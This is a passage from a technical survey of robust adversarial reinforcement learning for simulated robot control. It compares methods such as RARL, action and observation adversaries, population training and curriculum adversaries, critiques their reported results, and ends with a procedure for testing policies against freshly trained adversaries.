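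The equivalence has limits in both directions. An adversary limited to 6 newtons can imitate the heavier cart only while the acceleration stays at or below 3 m/s². It can also push in ways that no fixed mass would, such as backwards whether the cart is speeding up or braking, so the protagonist prepares for more than a wrong mass. Where the force acts also matters, since forces on a robot's feet cannot exactly reproduce the effect of a heavier torso.

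Training alternates between the players:

1. Give both networks random starting weights.
2. Hold the adversary fixed, run episodes, and update the protagonist to raise its return. Do this for a set number of rounds.
3. Hold the protagonist fixed and update the adversary in the same way, to lower the protagonist's return.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

While one player is fixed, it is part of the other's environment. Each player therefore faces an ordinary MDP when it is its turn to train, and any standard algorithm can update its policy. Pinto and colleagues used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a policy-gradient method that restricts how much the policy may change in one update. If training reaches a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, the protagonist has a maximin policy. Training is not guaranteed to reach such a pair, and it can become unstable or prepare the protagonist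 for only one particular adversary.

The designer sets the adversary's strength by limiting the force it can apply. With a limit of zero, RARL is ordinary reinforcement learning. If the limit is very high, the adversary can prevent the protagonist from ever achieving the task, leaving it nothing to learn. Pinto and colleagues compare the limit to the percentile in conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average return over the worst fraction of cases, because a stronger adversary concentrates training on worse outcomes. They give no formula for converting force into a percentile, so the designer has to find a suitable limit by experiment.

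### Tests on five simulated robots

The five tasks ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that most later work also uses. InvertedPendulum is a pole on a cart, and the adversary pushed the middle of the pole. Swimmer is a chain of three links in a thick fluid, and the adversary pushed its centre. Hopper has one leg, and the adversary pushed its foot. Walker2d and HalfCheetah both have two legs. The adversary pushed both feet in each, and also the torso in HalfCheetah, which is built to run. For each task, Pinto and colleagues used RARL to train 50 policies from different random starting points, then compared them with policies trained with TRPO alone.

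The table gives the average return of the best policy from each method, with its standard deviation, when nobody disturbed the robot.

| Task | TRPO alone | RARL | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 | 0 |
| HalfCheetah | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 | +6.9% |
| Swimmer | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 | −1.1% |
| Hopper | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 | −0.7% |
| Walker2d | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 | +8.0% |

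These results don't measure robustness, because the policies were tested under the nominal model's conditions. They show that training with an adversary reduced performance little or not at all under those conditions, at least for the best of many runs. Performance improved on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. No policy can beat the optimal policy for the nominal model on that model, so TRPO alone must have stopped short of the optimum in these two tasks. The adversary's pushes may have helped the search by forcing the protagonist into states that it would not otherwise have tried.

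Pinto and colleagues sorted the policies by return and found that RARL produced fewer low-return policies than TRPO on HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Hopper. This makes training more dependable, but the robots were not disturbed in this test. They then froze each protagonist and trained a new adversary against it. The RARL policies kept higher returns than the TRPO policies, as expected given that they had trained against similar adversaries. The new adversaries also learned effective attacks. In the pendulum task, when the cart was moving and the pole stood upright, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up further and risk running out of track. A push the other way would have let the protagonist recover by slowing down.

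Finally, Pinto and colleagues varied the mass of the pendulum and of the torsos of HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, and varied friction for the last three. RARL policies lost less return than TRPO policies in both tests, and did better for most combinations of mass and friction on Hopper and HalfCheetah. On Hopper and Walker2d, the protagonists coped with changes in torso mass even though their adversaries had pushed only on the feet and could not have reproduced the effect of those changes exactly.

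But, as in Morimoto and Doya's pendulum test, the only baseline was trained on a single unmodified simulator. Without a comparison against training with random pushes or randomly varied masses, we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the adversary's skill and how much from training with any disturbance at all.

### What the adversary may control

A designer can also let the adversary interfere elsewhere. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) matches each point of attack with real faults. Altered observations represent sensor errors; altered actions represent actuator noise, limited power or broken actuators; and altered transitions represent the gap between simulator and reality. In every row of the table below, the protagonist maximizes its expected return and the adversary minimizes it. The rows differ in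 how the adversary affects a step.

| Adversary controls | Next state comes from | Adversary sees | Limit | Failures it can imitate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forces on the body | $P(\cdot\mid s,a,f)$ | True state | Size and location of the force | Wind, knocks, some errors in mass and friction |
| The whole action, sometimes | $P(\cdot\mid s,a)$ or, with probability $\alpha$, $P(\cdot\mid s,\bar a)$ | True state | Probability $\alpha$ | Sudden pushes, brief loss of control |
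| Part of every action | $P(\cdot\mid s,(1-\alpha)a+\alpha\bar a)$ | True state | Share $\alpha$ | Steady interfering forces, wrong mass |
| Observations | $P(\cdot\mid s,a)$, where $a$ depends on a false reading $\hat s$ | True state | Set $B(s)$ of allowed readings | Sensor error, tampering with sensors |
| Simulator parameters | $P_k(\cdot\mid s,a)$ | The protagonist's estimated value in each simulator $k$ | Distance from the designer's distribution | Wrong mass, friction or motor strength |

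### Interference with actions

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, proposed two versions of the action adversary. In the probabilistic version, the robot carries out the protagonist's action $a$ with probability $1-\alpha$ and the adversary's action $\bar a$ otherwise. In the noisy version, it always carries out the blend $(1-\alpha)a+\alpha\bar a$. They associate the first with abrupt events, such as someone shoving the robot, and the second with constant disturbances, such as the robot being heavier than expected.

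The two versions lead to different games. Write $Q(s,u)$ for the value of carrying out action $u$ in state $s$ and continuing from there. In the probabilistic version, the value of a step is

$$(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\,Q(s,\bar a).$$

The protagonist's choice appears only in the first term and the adversary's only in the second, so neither gains by hiding its choice from the other. Tessler and colleagues prove that at least one optimal policy is therefore deterministic, and that an exact version of their algorithm converges to the value of the game.

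In the noisy version, the value is $Q(s,(1-\alpha)a+\alpha\bar a)$, which need not split in this way. Suppose actions lie between −1 and 1, $\alpha$ is 0.1, and the reward is the square of the blended action, so larger actions in either direction earn more. If the protagonist always plays 1, the adversary plays −1 and the protagonist earns $(0.9-0.1)^2=0.64$. If the protagonist instead plays 1 or −1 with equal probability, it earns at least 0.81 on average, because the adversary must act without seeing which one was chosen. Tessler and colleagues nevertheless trained deterministic policies for both versions, so their method for the noisy one is a heuristic.

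The designer chooses only the number $\alpha$, which implies an uncertainty set without the designer having to write one down. Tessler and colleagues show that the probabilistic version is a robust MDP in which nature may mix each nominal transition with a share $\alpha$ of the transitions that other actions would cause. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) points out that this version is closely related to total variation sets. Mixing in a share $\alpha$ moves at most $\alpha$ of the probability, so every such model lies inside a total variation ball of radius $\alpha$. The ball also contains models with jumps that no action could produce. Because an action adversary is limited to effects that the robot's actions can produce, it avoids those absurd models but also misses any fault that the robot's own motors could not cause,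 such as a crosswind on a robot with no motor that moves it sideways.

Tessler and colleagues adapted DDPG, an algorithm that learns a deterministic policy together with an estimate of $Q$. They tuned the settings on Hopper, trying five values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.2 and testing on masses that had not occurred in training. The probabilistic version did best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15, but the noisy version showed no clear pattern. They then used $\alpha=0.1$ on other MuJoCo robots, varying the mass and sometimes replacing the chosen action with a random one. Both versions beat ordinary DDPG on most robots, even without any disturbance.

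Another experiment supports the idea that the adversary helps the search. When Tessler and colleagues collected the training data without letting the adversary act, the probabilistic version lost its advantage over DDPG. The noisy version kept most of its advantage, so some of its benefit came from the pessimistic training objective. On InvertedPendulum, the probabilistic version did worse than DDPG. They suggest that settings tuned on Hopper did not suit the pendulum, or that an adversary with even a tenth of the control made balancing too hard.

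In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024) confirmed how much the limit matters. On most robots, policies trained with the noisy adversary at $\alpha=0.2$ kept a larger share of their return when the mass changed than policies trained at $\alpha=0.01$, but for Hopper and HalfCheetah they earned clearly less in the unmodified simulator. Liu and colleagues therefore adjust the limit during training. They raise the adversary's share when the distance between the two players' actions is below its recent average and lower it when the distance is above.

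### False observations

An adversary can also leave the robot and its surroundings alone and change only what the protagonist sees. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, give the example of a car that plans its route from GPS. If the reading is slightly off, the car may drive into a wall although neither the car nor the road has changed. In their state-adversarial MDP, the adversary sees the true state $s$ and picks a reading $\nu(s)$ from a set $B(s)$ of nearby states. The protagonist acts on the reading, and the next state depends on the truth:

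$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu:\ \nu(s)\in B(s)}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot|\nu(s_t)).$$

In experiments $B(s)$ is usually a box, in which every measured number may be wrong by up to a fixed amount.

For a fixed policy, finding the worst adversary is again an ordinary MDP. The protagonist's problem is harder than in RARL because the adversary can make several true states produce the same reading. The protagonist cannot optimize its policy state by state, since changing its response to a reading affects all of those states. A change that helps in one may hurt in another, and Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which no memoryless policy is best for all starting states. A randomized policy can also outperform every deterministic one.

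One remedy is to make the policy respond similarly to similar readings. Zhang and colleagues prove that false readings lower the value of a policy by at most

$$2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]R_{\max}\cdot\max_{s}\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big),$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward and $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance between the action probabilities for the true and the false reading. They therefore penalize that distance during training. As a guarantee, the bound is weak. With $\gamma=0.99$, the factor before the distance is 19,802 times $R_{\max}$, while no two returns can differ by more than 200 times $R_{\max}$. The bound thus tells a designer something only if false readings shift less than about 1 percent of the action probability.

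Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, showed that smoothness does not remove every weakness. They computed the exact optimal policy for a small grid with a target and several traps, using no neural network. An adversary that could shift the observed position by one square repeatedly led this policy into a trap. A policy with a small memory avoided almost all of the harm. An agent that remembers its earlier observations and moves can notice when a new observation does not fit them.

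Zhang and colleagues' method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), alternates between training the protagonist and the adversary, as RARL does. Its adversary is a network that outputs false readings. The protagonist can have a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. Both players learn by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a simpler relative of TRPO. For each method and robot, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents, attacked them with six kinds of adversary in hundreds of configurations, and reported results for the agent with median robustness. Each cell in the table below gives the average return without an attack, followed by the average return under the strongest attack.

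| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 3167 / 636 | 4472 / 1086 | 5687 / −872 | 7117 / −660 |
| Smoothness penalty | 3705 / 1076 | 4487 / 2908 | 4292 / 2511 | 3632 / 3028 |
| ATLA, no memory | 2559 / 976 | 3138 / 2213 | 4894 / 33 | 5417 / 2170 |
| ATLA with memory | 3487 / 1224 | 3920 / 3219 | 5612 / 716 | 5766 / 2485 |
| ATLA with memory and penalty | 3291 / 1772 | 3842 / 3239 | 5359 / 3765 | 6157 / 4806 |

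The negative returns mean that the adversary tricked the robot into moving backwards. Memory gave little protection without an adversary in training, and the return of such an agent fell to −886 on HalfCheetah. The agent trained with the adversary, memory and penalty together was the most robust on all four robots. The penalty helped most on Ant, where the adversary has to choose errors for 111 measurements.

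A later test was less favourable to ATLA. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) attacked each agent with 2,328 trained adversaries. The most damaging cut ATLA's return from 5401 to 343 on HalfCheetah, from 3261 to 869 on Hopper and from 6132 to 222 on Walker2d. Agents trained with only the smoothness penalty did better on all three, with worst returns of 3796, 1129 and 401. But Andam and colleagues tested each method separately, using networks without memory, so they did not test the combination that had done best in 2021.

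Their own method, Advis, has no trained adversary. It calculates how far any allowed false reading could move the policy's output. It then uses these limits to build a pessimistic version of the policy, which gives actions that turned out well the lowest probability a false reading could cause, and actions that turned out badly the highest. It estimates the pessimistic policy's return from episodes the ordinary policy has already played, giving more weight to those the pessimistic policy would have produced more often. Training penalizes a low estimate or a large drop from the ordinary return. Advis had the highest worst return on all three robots (4111, 1569 and 2155), but on Hopper and Walker2d its return without an attack was well below ATLA's.

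Training without a second player is also faster. In Andam and colleagues' measurements on HalfCheetah, ATLA took about 2.1 times as long to train as PPO, and Advis took about 1.4 times as long when it used batches of similar size. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) also addresses the extra training. It notes that earlier alternating methods needed twice as many training steps and relied on algorithms that learn only from the current policy's data. It proposes an off-policy alternative, which can also learn from data gathered under earlier policies.

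### Control of the simulator's parameters

If the designer mainly fears a wrong mass or friction coefficient, the adversary can choose those numbers directly. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, start with a collection of simulators that have different physical parameters and a distribution $\rho$ over them. Their adversary replaces $\rho$ with less favourable weights $w$:

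$$\max_\pi\ \min_{w:\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(w\|\rho)\le\kappa}\ \sum_k w_k\,R(\pi,P_k),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(w\|\rho)=\sum_k w_k\ln\frac{w_k}{\rho_k}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the weights have moved from $\rho$, and the budget $\kappa$ limits that distance. If $h_k$ is the protagonist's score in simulator $k$, the worst weights are proportional to $\rho_k e^{-\beta h_k}$. A simple search finds the $\beta$ that uses up the budget, so no second neural network is needed. Suppose three equally likely simulators have scores of 10, 9 and 7. A budget of 0.19 gives $\beta=0.5$ and weights of about 0.14, 0.23 and 0.63. A budget of zero leaves the weights equal, which is domain randomization. With a budget of $\ln 3$, about 1.1, the adversary can put all the weight on the worst simulator.

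To get the scores, Kim and Sreenath take states and actions from recent training, advance each simulator by one step, and average the values that the protagonist's critic assigns to the results. This takes less computation than running full episodes in every simulator, but it makes the weights depend on how accurate the critic is.

Their method, RAPO, adds a second adversary that acts at every step. It may shift the distribution of the next state, within a KL budget $\epsilon$, toward states of low value. The worst average then has the form

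$$\min_{p:\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\|\hat p)\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_p[v]=\max_{\eta>0}\Big\{-\frac1\eta\ln\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\big[e^{-\eta v}\big]-\frac{\epsilon}{\eta}\Big\},$$

which turns a search over all distributions into a search for one number, $\eta$. In the previous section's example, three next states had values of 10, 6 and 0 and probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A budget of 0.069 gives $\eta=0.1$, changes the probabilities to about 0.55, 0.23 and 0.21, and lowers the average from 8.2 to 6.9. A transition with a nominal probability of zero stays impossible. Repeating the search at every step would be slow, so a small network learns to predict $\eta$ from the state and action.

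Kim and Sreenath argue that this formula covers the whole uncertainty set, whereas an adversary like RARL's can miss parts of it. In practice, their simulators are deterministic, and the formula reweights only the next states that the collection of simulators produces. If no simulator produces a certain failure, no choice of $\eta$ can add it. The guarantee of full coverage holds only as the number of simulators goes to infinity.

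One experiment on Walker2d varied mass, inertia, friction and motor strength one at a time between 0.5 and 1.5 times the nominal value. RAPO matched PPO between 0.8 and 1.2. Outside that range, it had higher returns than PPO, domain randomization, RARL and EPOpt, which trains on the worst fraction of sampled simulators. RARL was unstable in this comparison.

Kim and Sreenath also simulated a quadrotor that must steer a load hanging from a cable. In training, the load weighed up to 0.25 kilograms and the cable was up to 0.5 metres long. The test doubled both limits and the range of random forces. PPO crashed in 40 percent of episodes, RARL in 25 percent, domain randomization in 12 percent and RAPO in none. In the episodes without a crash, the load strayed from its path by an average of 15.2 centimetres with RARL and 9.4 with RAPO. They state that the crash rates come from 20 episodes, but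 20 episodes cannot yield a rate of 12 percent, so the actual number is unclear. If it was 20 for each method, RAPO could plausibly have had no crashes even with a true crash rate above 10 percent.

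## Why can training against an adversary miss the worst case?

Alternating training does not always produce a maximin policy. The updates can destabilize the system, or the protagonist can learn to beat only the adversary it trained with. The adversary can also converge to a weak attack, which makes the protagonist look safer than it is. These problems can occur together, but they have different causes and remedies.

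### Unstable training

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, studied RARL in linear-quadratic control, where the exact answer is known. In their simplest example, the state $x$ is a single number, and the agent's control $u$ and the adversary's disturbance $w$ both act on it:

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+Cw_t,\qquad \text{cost}_t=Qx_t^2+R_uu_t^2-R_ww_t^2 .$$

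The agent minimizes the total cost and the adversary maximizes it. As in H-infinity control, the last term penalizes the adversary for the force it uses. Both players respond in proportion to the state, with $u=-Kx$ and $w=-Lx$, so a single number, the gain, determines each policy. The example sets $A=2.7$, $B=-0.45$, $C=-0.15$, $Q=R_u=1$ and $R_w=2.0736$. The equilibrium is about $K=-5.50$ and $L=0.88$.

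Suppose training starts with $K=-4.6$. With no disturbance, each step multiplies the state by $A-BK=0.63$, so the state shrinks to zero. But a steady push $w$ holds the state at $Cw/(1-0.63)$, and the cost per step is then

$$\Big[\frac{(Q+R_uK^2)\,C^2}{(1-|A-BK|)^2}-R_w\Big]w^2\approx(3.64-2.07)\,w^2 .$$

The bracket is positive, so the adversary benefits at every step and benefits more by pushing harder, which makes its best response unbounded. With $K=-6.6$, the state changes sign at each step, so the most damaging push also alternates in direction. The fraction is then about 1.88, which is below $R_w$, so the adversary's penalty for pushing endlessly exceeds its benefit. Zhang, Hu and Başar call such a gain robustly stabilizing. In this system, any $K$ between about −8.2 and −3.8 is stable without a disturbance, but only values between about −6.66 and −4.95 are robustly stabilizing.

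When they trained the adversary against $K=-4.6$, its gain $L$ moved directly into the unstable region, even with extremely small steps. Starting from a state of 1, the agent's total cost is 37 when $L=0$ and 103 when $L=2$. It grows without limit as $L$ approaches 2.47, where the state stops shrinking.

A robustly stabilizing start does not guarantee stable training either. Against $K=-6.6$, the adversary has a well-defined best response of $L=-2.56$, which raises the agent's cost from 48 to 54. Now freeze the adversary and let the agent improve. The adversary pushes with 2.56 times the state, so it pays $2.07\times2.56^2\approx13.6$ times the squared state at every step, and the agent's cost per step is

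$$(1+K^2-13.6)\,x^2 .$$

This is negative whenever $K$ is between −3.55 and 3.55. The agent can then lower its total cost by letting the state grow, because the frozen adversary is still penalized for its pushes. Training therefore weakens the control until, near $K=-2.92$, the state stops shrinking and the total cost falls without limit, so the best response to this adversary is to leave the system unstable. Without the adversary, the same gain would multiply the state by 1.38 at each step.

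As a remedy, Zhang, Hu and Başar propose a double loop, in which the adversary trains to its full best response after each small update of $K$, before the agent moves again. They prove that if the steps are small enough and the first $K$ is robustly stabilizing, every later $K$ is too, and the gains converge to the equilibrium with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ after $N$ updates. The robust policy gradient for rectangular sets also finds the worst model again before each update. The drawback is that every step the agent takes requires a full round of adversary training.

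In simulations, schedules that needed less computation often worked too. Starting from a robustly stabilizing gain, the players usually reached the equilibrium when they alternated single steps or moved simultaneously. Some schedules with several adversary steps per agent step failed even from such a gain. Zhang, Hu and Başar also show how to repair a bad starting gain by adjusting $K$ to reduce the largest ratio of error to disturbance before the game begins. This moved $K=-4.6$ into the robustly stabilizing range, and alternating single steps then converged.

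These results come from a linear system, and the failures occurred with exact gradients, so neither sampling noise nor neural networks caused them. The example does not carry over exactly to RARL. Pinto and colleagues capped the adversary's force but did not penalize its use, so their protagonist could not benefit from such a penalty. But RARL, like the example, trains each player for many rounds against an opponent whose policy is held fixed.

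Restraining the adversary can also help. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) penalizes an adversary in simulated traffic for departing from a reference model of how vehicles move. The paper proves that, in an idealized version of the game, gradual alternating updates form a contraction, like the robust Bellman map, and so converge to an equilibrium.

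### Overfitting to one adversary

Training can also converge and still produce a fragile policy. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) describes a robot that must walk east while an adversary blows wind from the north or the south. If the adversary always blows from the north in a given state, the robot learns to lean north there. It may then fall over when the wind stops or comes from the south.

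Making the adversary's actions random at each step helps little. Neural-network policies for continuous control usually draw each action from a Gaussian distribution. The robot can lean against the average push if the spread is small, and the pushes mostly cancel if it is large. For example, the average of 100 independent pushes of 10 newtons, each randomly north or south, is typically only about 1 newton. Neither prepares the robot for a strong wind that keeps blowing from one side. For that, the adversary has to pick a direction at random at the start of each episode and keep it until the end. This is a mixed strategy over whole policies, which a single Gaussian policy without memory cannot represent.

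Vinitsky and colleagues approximate such a mixture with a population. They start several adversaries from different random weights and draw one with equal probability for each episode. The protagonist learns from every episode, and each adversary learns only from its own. For $n$ adversaries, the objective is

$$\max_\pi\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\nu_i}R(\pi,\nu_i).$$

If every adversary could find an exact best response, all $n$ terms would be equal and the population would have the same maximin policy as a single adversary. Any benefit of the population must therefore come from the training process. While the protagonist learns to cancel one adversary's pushes, another can learn to exploit the change. Vinitsky and colleagues rely on random starts and noisy updates, rather than a reward for diversity, to keep the adversaries different.

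To check for overfitting, several protagonists were trained from different random seeds, each with its own adversary, and the adversaries were then swapped. Protagonists trained with one adversary earned high returns against their own and much lower returns against adversaries from other seeds. All of these adversaries had the same force limit, so the high returns at the end of training were a poor measure of worst-case performance. Protagonists trained with three adversaries did well against both their own and those from other seeds.

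The swap alone does not prove that the population made the protagonists stronger, since three adversaries that share the training time might each be weaker than one trained alone. Vinitsky and colleagues also tested the protagonists without an adversary in simulators with altered physics. They used one range of masses and friction coefficients to tune the settings, and eight other combinations of friction as a held-out test. Each cell below gives the average return over ten seeds, first in the tuning range and then on the held-out test.

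| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1182 / 472 | 1094 / 913 | 2039 / 1598 | 2021 / 1565 |
| HalfCheetah | 5659 / 5592 | 5593 / 5664 | 5912 / 6046 | 6323 / 6406 |
| Ant | 6336 / 2908 | 6349 / 3206 | 6432 / 3272 | 6438 / 3203 |

Training against a single adversary nearly doubled Hopper's return on the held-out test but lowered it slightly in the tuning range, and it made little difference to HalfCheetah. Training against a population of adversaries helped Hopper a great deal and HalfCheetah moderately, but on Ant it was barely better than training against one. The weak single-adversary results differ from those Pinto and colleagues reported for RARL. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect the difference comes from where the adversary acts. Their adversaries added to the robot's motor commands, whereas those in RARL pushed on hand-picked parts of the body.

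Adding adversaries does not always help. On Hopper, held-out return rose up to three adversaries and then roughly declined. Total training was fixed, so each adversary in a larger population trained less, but Vinitsky and colleagues did not show that this caused the decline. They also leave open whether populations work because they approximate a mixed strategy or because several attempts are more likely to produce one strong adversary. In a separate comparison, populations were competitive with domain randomization.

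### When the search stops at a weak attack

An adversary may also be weak because its training got stuck. The protagonist's return is neither concave in the protagonist's weights nor convex in the adversary's, so gradient steps can stop at an attack that no small change improves, even though a very different attack would do far more damage. *Keep on Going* (2025), which trains humanoid robots, observes that a zero-sum game does not guarantee that the adversary keeps improving, and that the protagonist may then overfit to a weak adversary. The paper gives the adversary an extra reward for causing safety failures.

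Langevin dynamics helps the search by adding noise to the network weights. An ordinary update moves the weights $\theta$ uphill on an objective $J$. A Langevin update also adds a random vector $\xi$ drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\nabla J(\theta)+\sqrt{2\eta T}\,\xi .$$

With a fixed objective and small steps $\eta$, the weights keep moving and visit each setting with a frequency proportional to $e^{J(\theta)/T}$. They spend most of their time at good settings but can still leave a poor local optimum. The temperature $T$ controls how widely they vary. In 2020, Parameswaran Kamalaruban and coauthors applied this method to both players to find a distribution over policies for each, as the wind example requires. They called it MixedNE-LD, short for mixed Nash equilibrium by Langevin dynamics.

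Stackelberg training changes what the protagonist's update takes into account. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits first and a follower responds. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, make the protagonist the leader, which matches how designers choose a policy before they know the conditions. If $\theta$ and $\psi$ are the weights of protagonist and adversary, $f$ is the protagonist's return and $\psi^*(\theta)$ is the adversary's best response, then the protagonist follows

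$$\frac{df}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}+\frac{d\psi^*}{d\theta}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\psi}.$$

RARL uses only the first term, which treats the adversary as fixed. The second term accounts for how the adversary will adapt. In a zero-sum game, the second term vanishes once the adversary reaches an unconstrained best response, because no small change in $\psi$ can then lower $f$. It matters while the adversary is still learning, or if its goal is not the exact opposite of the protagonist's.

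Huang and colleagues change the adversary's goal too. Their adversary maximizes

$$-\alpha f+(1-\alpha)\,V^*(\psi),$$

where $V^*(\psi)$ is the best return that any agent could earn under those conditions, which they estimate by training a third agent. With $\alpha=1$ this is the usual worst-case game, and with $\alpha=1/2$ the adversary maximizes regret. Such an adversary gains nothing from making the task impossible for everyone.

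In a simulated highway merge, a zero-sum adversary soon learned to block the main lane with another car, and the protagonist learned only to drive to the end of the ramp. With $\alpha=1/2$ and Stackelberg updates, the protagonist learned to merge and then immediately change lanes again to get clear of the other car, and it did much better across a range of driving styles. In a lunar-landing task with delayed controls, its advantage was mainly at delays of up to three steps. Values of 0.4 and 0.5 for $\alpha$ worked well, while 0.6 and 1 made the agent too cautious. When Huang and colleagues kept $\alpha$ at 1/2 and changed only the update rule, the Stackelberg version trained more steadily than ordinary alternation. However, the Stackelberg version converges only to a local solution, and the computation for its second derivatives grows with the square of the number of weights.

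A curriculum begins with an easy opponent and gradually makes it harder. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) does this by making the adversary less rational at first. In this method, QARL, the adversary picks an action with probability proportional to $e^{-J/\alpha}$, where $J$ is the return the protagonist would get and the temperature $\alpha$ (unrelated to the weight above) controls how random the choice is. Suppose one push would leave the protagonist with a return of 10 and another with 6. At a temperature of 100, the adversary picks the more harmful push 51 percent of the time; at 4, 73 percent; and at 1, 98 percent. QARL draws temperatures from a distribution and shifts it toward zero as long as the protagonist's average return stays above a threshold. The protagonist therefore ends up playing the usual game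 without having to solve it from the start.

Reddi and colleagues compared QARL with other methods on 15 simulated control tasks. All the methods used soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that rewards random behaviour and estimates action values with two critic networks. The researchers reported each method's change relative to SAC without an adversary. "Performance" appears to mean the return against a new adversary trained after the protagonist was frozen. "Robustness" is the return without an adversary under altered conditions, such as different masses and friction. Curriculum adversarial training (CAT) raises the adversary's strength on a schedule set by hand.

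| Method | Performance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| MixedNE-LD | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| CAT | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

All four methods improved robustness to altered physics, but only QARL improved performance. Reddi and colleagues had chosen strong adversaries, and they attribute the performance losses to forces that kept the protagonists from learning the task. They also tested a curriculum that automatically raised the maximum force. It did worse than SAC on both robustness and performance, so in these tests the gradual increase in the adversary's rationality mattered, and gradually increasing its force did not have the same effect.

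Critic ensembles address errors in the value estimates that guide both players. As the adversary changes, the value of the same action also changes, and a single critic can be badly wrong. *UACER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives each player several critics with different starting weights and activation functions. The players learn from the critics' average estimate plus a multiple of their standard deviation. The multiple starts near 1, which encourages the players to try actions the critics disagree about, and shrinks toward zero during training.

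Wu, Zhang and colleagues built UACER on top of QARL and trained each method with five seeds. They then froze the protagonists and trained a new adversary against each one. The table shows the average returns and their spread.

| Method | Cartpole swing-up (sparse) | Walker run | Hopper hop | Cheetah run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | 107 ± 183 | 258 ± 50 | 14 ± 16 | 268 ± 52 |
| MixedNE-LD | 0 ± 0 | 233 ± 42 | 15 ± 14 | 227 ± 54 |
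| CAT | 0 ± 0 | 229 ± 24 | 10 ± 10 | 193 ± 14 |
| QARL | 111 ± 189 | 254 ± 47 | 9 ± 8 | 293 ± 42 |
| UACER | 335 ± 7 | 342 ± 8 | 97 ± 17 | 313 ± 30 |

UACER did best on all four tasks, by a wide margin on three. QARL did slightly better than RARL on two and slightly worse on the others, so its clear advantage in the original tests did not reappear. The spreads must be standard deviations, although the paper labels them standard errors, because returns in the cartpole task are never negative, and five such returns averaging 107 cannot have a standard error of 183.

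*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, returns to two critics and penalizes large disagreements between them. SAC uses the lower of its two estimates, so when an adversary makes the estimates diverge, the protagonist undervalues its actions. The method, RACER, also discourages the adversary from attacking when the robot is already close to falling, since the protagonist learns little from those episodes. Against new adversaries, RACER averaged 300 on the walker and 310 on the cheetah, ahead of RARL and QARL but no better than UACER, which the comparison omits. On a third task, standing with the hopper, it averaged 190 with a standard deviation of 191. The SAC returns in the table are not comparable because SAC faced no adversary in the test.

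### Testing with fresh adversaries

The return at the end of training shows only how the protagonist does against an opponent it already knows. A better test looks for its weaknesses directly:

1. Freeze the protagonist.
2. Give the new adversaries the same powers and limits as the adversary in the intended uncertainty set.
3. Train many of them from different starting weights and with different settings, and record how many there were, how long each trained and which settings the search covered.
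4. Run the most damaging one again on new episodes and report the protagonist's average return.

The last step needs new episodes because the lowest of several hundred noisy averages is partly low by chance.

If the search produces adversaries $\nu_1,\dots,\nu_n$, then

$$\min_{\nu}R(\pi,\nu)\ \le\ \min_{i}R(\pi,\nu_i).$$

The left side is the true worst-case return and the right side is the test result, so the test gives an upper bound on the worst-case return. Equivalently, as *Adversarial Policies* (2019) notes for simulated robot contests, a trained adversary gives a lower bound on exploitability. A successful attack proves that the protagonist has a weakness, but a failed attack may mean only that the adversary was poor. In the linear-quadratic example with $K=-4.6$, a tester who stopped training the adversary at $L=2$ would report a cost of 103, although the true worst case is infinite.

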